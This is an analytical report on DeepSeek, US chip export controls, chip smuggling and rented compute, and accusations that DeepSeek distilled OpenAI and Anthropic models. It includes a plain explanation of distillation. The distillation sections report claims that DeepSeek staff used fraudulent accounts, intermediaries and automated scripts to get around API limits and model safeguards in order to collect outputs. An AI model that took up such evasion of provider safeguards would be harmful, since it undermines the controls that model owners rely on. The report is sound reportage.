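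In January 2026 Moolenaar made a different charge, based on documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. In a letter to Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, he said that DeepSeek's achievement followed extensive technical assistance from Nvidia (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Such assistance complicates the story that Chinese engineers overcame American restrictions alone, because some of the expertise may have come from Nvidia. It is not evidence of smuggling, however, since Nvidia would only have been helping a customer use its chips well.

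### Smuggled and rented chips in 2026

Much more evidence of smuggling came out in November 2026, most of it about other companies. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed drew the most attention, partly because of allegations about Jensen Huang's relationship with its former chief executive, Alice Huang. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises that month. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

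On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government was still examining whether the company had broken local law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). He added that Singapore had questioned Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution. Megaspeed says it follows US export rules. Prosecutors had announced no charges against the company as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

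Prosecutors have brought other cases. The US Department of Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. They include the three people in the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to send AI servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, that case would involve more than three times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

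Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total far higher in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues' public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has a legitimate explanation. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first sent them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Ordinary servers also fall under the same customs code. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical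 of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value of such shipments at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The price is good evidence that many of these servers contained AI chips, but weaker evidence of smuggling, since servers with licensed H20s or H200s would also raise the average. The larger estimate also relies on SemiAnalysis's private sources.

These figures conflict with one part of Amodei's argument. He had written that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. If SemiAnalysis's figures are even roughly right, smuggling reached about the scale he thought unlikely.

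Chinese companies could also use banned chips legally by renting them in other countries. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, had projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Chinese companies would then have legal access to the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted the controls to deny China.

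The rule of 19 November 2026 was meant to stop this by requiring data centres outside the United States to get a US licence before supplying significant computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent said a future model could take longer to develop because of the rule, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for new data centres. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The rule leaves at least one gap. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

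### DeepSeek's Huawei order

DeepSeek has meanwhile turned to Chinese chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes the plan to people familiar with it. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make, according to The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026). By Huawei's published specifications, each chip does about half as many low-precision calculations per second as an H100, so 160,000 of them would match about 80,000 H100s on that measure.

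An order for inference chips leaves DeepSeek dependent on Nvidia for training. Inference is easier to move to a new supplier because it can run on many small groups of chips, while a training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, with mature software. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors that moving training as well was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

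The US chip controls have helped create demand for Huawei's chips, as their critics predicted. But Huawei's chips can't yet replace Nvidia's, mainly because China can't make enough of them. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity in November, and an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues said buyers like DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips.

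### The size of the US lead

Porat's "year-plus" estimate, given at Davos in January 2025, was an executive's overall judgement, and she cited no test for it. A few days later Amodei gave a shorter figure and explained his comparison. He judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older, based on the time between Anthropic's training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's training of V3. He still thought Claude was clearly better at practical programming. The gap is shorter still for reasoning models when measured by release date, since R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview.

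In January 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that the West's response to R1 had been a "massive overreaction" and put leading Chinese companies about six months behind. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported his view that they were "just months behind the US". It is consistent to think that R1 was a smaller surprise than investors believed and that the US lead is short. His estimate, like Porat's, was a judgement rather than a measurement.

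Later estimates rely on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions and tasks. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models that companies offer only as a service. Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in October, but only in cybersecurity skill. Both comparisons cover only public models, so they miss any lead American companies have in unreleased models.

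These numbers, which run from twelve months to three, compare different things, so they should not be read as a steady decline. Measured by release dates, the gap was already about four months when R1 appeared. It is safer to conclude that the best Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the American leaders since January 2025. Amodei had expected keeping up to become much harder once reasoning models became expensive to train, but by late 2026 that had not happened on public benchmarks.

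The three-month figure is also for Moonshot, not DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights too, so its best public model must have been further behind on Raschka's measure. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues considered Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable to the November rule, because they would have to rent computing power from Chinese rivals, whereas DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so its greater difficulty is the wait for new chips. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) listed both Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies that had been catching up with their American rivals and said the new restrictions could slow them.

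A short American lead is poor evidence that Chinese efficiency made the controls fail. Chinese developers also used smuggled and rented chips, and perhaps trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Without the controls, they might have caught up entirely. The November rule is a better test because it removes much of the rented capacity at once. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the most likely reason is a shortage of chips. If the gap stays at a few months and smuggling has not replaced the rented chips, that would suggest that efficiency can make up for the shortage.

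## Whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models

On 28 January 2025, the day after the selloff, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly obtained data from OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek had trained on that data, R1 would have relied partly on work that OpenAI had paid for and had not agreed to share. Companies would still need to build expensive models for cheap ones like R1 to learn from, so investors would have had less reason to fear for chip sales. It would also weaken the claim that Chinese engineers had overcome the chip controls by ingenuity alone.

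### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. For example, the developer might prompt the teacher with "What do 12 pens cost at three for $2?" and the teacher might output "12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and 4 × $2 = $8." The developer collects many thousands of such questions and answers and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. If the student assigns a probability of only 0.2 to "4" after "12 pens make", its error on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability, and at 0.9 the error is about 0.1. After enough examples, the student can work through similar problems outside the collection.

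A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Customers of a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private, mostly get only the text. Written-out reasoning is especially useful for training because it contains the method as well as the answer. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and showed users a summary.

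Whether distillation is legitimate depends mainly on whose model is used as the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek did this openly with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Outsiders may distil an open model if its licence allows it, as R1's does. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the outputs of their closed models to build competing ones. American companies and officials accuse DeepSeek of breaking such terms.

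### What Bloomberg reported in January 2025

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets developers use its models in their own programs. The researchers believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The sources said the individuals may have broken OpenAI's terms of service or evaded limits on how much data a customer may take.

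David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further on Fox News the same day. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but did not describe any. OpenAI was more cautious in its reply, saying it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond.

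Bloomberg's sources did not publicly say how much data had left, which models had produced it or how Microsoft had connected the individuals to DeepSeek. The report also did not establish that anyone had trained a model on the data, but the timing is consistent with that, since DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1 in January.

Later retellings dropped these qualifications. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says that both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed R1 was partially trained on ChatGPT. In Bloomberg's story, OpenAI was still reviewing the indications and Microsoft had said nothing on the record.

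### The accusations that followed

In April 2025 the House of Representatives' China committee concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Much of the support for this conclusion came from DeepSeek's competitors. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), leading American AI companies told the committee that they had "high confidence" in the accusation. CyberScoop quoted a letter in which an unnamed OpenAI executive said that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in OpenAI's models "to extract reasoning outputs".

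OpenAI sent the committee another memo on 12 February 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed for a story carried by the Taipei Times. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work while training R1's successors. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to disguise where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The memo's new claims mostly concern conduct after R1's release.

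Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these, or about 1%, though news reports often attribute the total to it. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million.

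Anthropic said that DeepSeek had collected step-by-step reasoning from Claude and had also used Claude to grade answers, which would supply scores for reinforcement learning. It said DeepSeek had also asked Claude for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that China censors. Anthropic linked the accounts to one another through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and said it had traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. These claims are more specific than anything in Bloomberg's first report, but Anthropic published them without the supporting records and gave no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude.

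On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also argued that models built this way rest on "fragile foundations", because American companies will get better at blocking the practice. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

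The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, says six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and lists the American models that several of them used.

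The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* credited Bloomberg with first reporting the advisory and noted that Beijing's awareness of the companies' activity would not mean it had directed them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise found no direct evidence of such direction in the advisory.

### How DeepSeek and Beijing answered

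DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, in September 2025. The company said that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added text written by AI. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. In its published exchange with *Nature*'s reviewers, DeepSeek denied that R1 had copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can check this account. The account also doesn't cover what Microsoft's researchers saw.

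Chinese officials responded to the September advisory within a day. China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and said the claims were groundless and reflected a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry as crediting China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

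The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, and the advisory itself calls it legitimate and useful. The disagreement is over permission. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, but the leading Chinese models are mostly open. DeepSeek's licence permits an American company to distil R1, so doing that isn't comparable to using false accounts to collect Claude's outputs.

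Some researchers outside China also found the public evidence thin. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, collected several such objections in July 2026. They concerned Moonshot, so they don't clear DeepSeek, but they apply to any accusation made without public evidence. A Moonshot employee added that Kimi K3 was publicly released only 15 days after Claude Fable 5, which was too little time to train a new model. This rules out building the whole model on Fable 5's outputs, but not using them in a short final stage of training.

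### Whether it happened

People at DeepSeek very likely collected outputs from American models in bulk at some point. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own records to trace such activity to DeepSeek employees, and Microsoft had noticed something similar before R1 made the company famous. All three have a commercial interest, but Microsoft raised its concern privately and months before the market panic, so it was not trying to exploit the panic.

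The accusers repeat one another, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. The House committee drew on OpenAI's testimony. SecureWorld's summary of the advisory includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, a detail Anthropic had published in February. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they did not publish the underlying records.

Mahmood (2026), an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, gave the House committee another kind of evidence in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testifying that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This shows that V3's training data included text from ChatGPT, but not how the text got there. By late 2024 the web contained many of ChatGPT's answers, and DeepSeek's account of its web data would explain the behaviour just as well as deliberate distillation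 would.

The case for distillation before R1's release therefore depends mostly on Microsoft's observation in autumn 2024 and OpenAI's statement to the committee. DeepSeek more likely than not used some of this data, but the evidence is much weaker than for its later models.

### Whether it could have contributed to R1

The advisory says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and names twelve that it says were used to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

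| Model named in the advisory | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| GPT-4 Mini | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| GPT-4 Nano | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
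| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have contributed to the original R1 or to the V3 base model it was built on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out too late even for the period the agencies give.

The most charitable explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in late May 2025 and kept the V3 name for new versions throughout that year. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews came out early enough to have contributed to the updated R1. FDD notes that some developers accused DeepSeek of using Gemini for it. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could have contributed only to later versions of V3. If this explanation is right, the advisory could be accurate about DeepSeek's conduct during 2025 but contain little about the original R1 that alarmed investors.

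OpenAI's o1 is also missing from the list. R1 nearly matched o1 in ability, and o1 would have been the obvious source of the reasoning outputs that OpenAI said DeepSeek had extracted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied general answers and worked solutions, but they aren't reasoning models of the same kind.

### How much it contributed

The best evidence that R1's reasoning did not depend on the outputs of American models is R1-Zero, a forerunner that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. A program checked R1-Zero's final answers, so this training did not involve imitating another model's outputs. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the training, compared with 79.8% for R1.

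R1's training began with a few thousand written examples, which DeepSeek added mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Citing the R1 paper, Mahmood thinks DeepSeek probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples from American models. But DeepSeek says the examples came from R1-Zero's answers, rewritten with the help of human annotators. Even if Mahmood is right, R1-Zero had already reached nearly the same score as R1 without them.

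The outputs of American models could have mattered more in training V3. Reinforcement learning works best on a base model that already solves some of the problems, and good worked solutions in the training data would have helped V3 solve them. DeepSeek's admission about its web data makes some indirect benefit likely, but nobody outside the company can say how large it was or whether deliberate distillation added to it.

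The accusers don't claim to know either. Mahmood told Congress that the effect of distillation on Chinese AI was hard to estimate, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, calls the gain from any one campaign "difficult to measure from the outside". Mahmood still sees it as a sign of distillation that Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones, arguing that independent research would not produce such a regular gap. But reading American companies' papers and imitating their products, as every competitor does, would also produce one.

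DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude may also matter more than their 1% share suggests. They would be negligible beside the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3, but developers use far less data in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's smaller models learned to reason from about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones could noticeably improve a model. Because Anthropic gave no dates, these exchanges can't count as evidence about R1.

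Anthropic argues that distillation leads people to wrongly see Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed. That is reasonable for models that learned heavily from American ones. Anthropic also claims that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which is less convincing. Claude generates its answers on chips that Anthropic owns or rents, and the developer of the student model needs its own chips mainly to train on those answers.

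### Whether distillation makes the $5.6 million misleading

The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". Their only source for the figure is DeepSeek's V3 report, and they don't estimate how much data went into V3 or what that data cost.

If "true cost" means what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is probably small. Suppose DeepSeek had bought five billion tokens, a generous estimate given that the agencies attribute "billions" to all six companies together over nearly two years. At o1-preview's output price of $60 per million, the tokens would have cost $300,000, about 5% of the published figure. At GPT-4o's output price of about $10 per million, they would have cost $50,000. The advisory also says that Chinese companies saved money by sharing subscriptions,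 which would lower the cost further.

The agencies may instead mean what American companies had spent to build the teacher models. That sum is enormous, but no developer's training figure includes what others spent to produce its data. OpenAI's costs, for example, don't include the labour of everyone who wrote the web pages its models were trained on.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is a rental price for a stated number of chip hours, and distillation doesn't change how many hours the chips ran. About 96% of those hours went to pre-training, for which DeepSeek denies having deliberately used AI-written text. The agencies have a better argument that they did not spell out. If V3 reached its quality partly by learning from GPT-4o, a company with no better model to learn from would have to spend more than $5.6 million. That would matter to an investor deciding whether OpenAI still needed its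 data centres, but less to one wondering how cheaply competitors could undercut OpenAI afterwards.

### Whether it broke a law or only a contract

Collecting OpenAI's outputs to train a competing model would break its terms of service, whichever methods DeepSeek used. The House committee called the conduct unlawful, and Kratsios's colleagues have called it theft. It is less clear which law it would break.

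Copyright is a poor fit because American law generally protects only works with a human author, and some of the researchers Shen quotes pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps confidential, but OpenAI sells its models' answers to the public. Just Security acknowledges that it is a novel question whether answers collected systematically can together reveal a trade secret.

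The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may fit better because it covers unauthorised access to computers, so the method of access matters. A customer who trains a model on answers obtained through a genuine account has broken a promise about how they would be used, while someone who opens accounts under false identities to get around a ban may have had no right to the access at all. Anthropic's accusation is therefore legally more serious than what Bloomberg first reported, when it was still uncertain whether the group had evaded any limits. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress in May 2025 to criminalise distillation that violates terms of service, which suggests that he did not think existing law was enough.

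Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on other people's writing without permission and face copyright lawsuits over it. Elon Musk said that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that American courts can hold those companies responsible, while prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial. This is a good reason for governments to treat the cases differently, but it doesn't show that one kind of copying is worse than the other.

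The US government can punish DeepSeek without settling whether it trained on the outputs of American models. To put a foreign company on its trade blacklist, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. Just Security recommends blacklisting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and imposing financial sanctions if they continue distilling American models. Beijing has promised countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.
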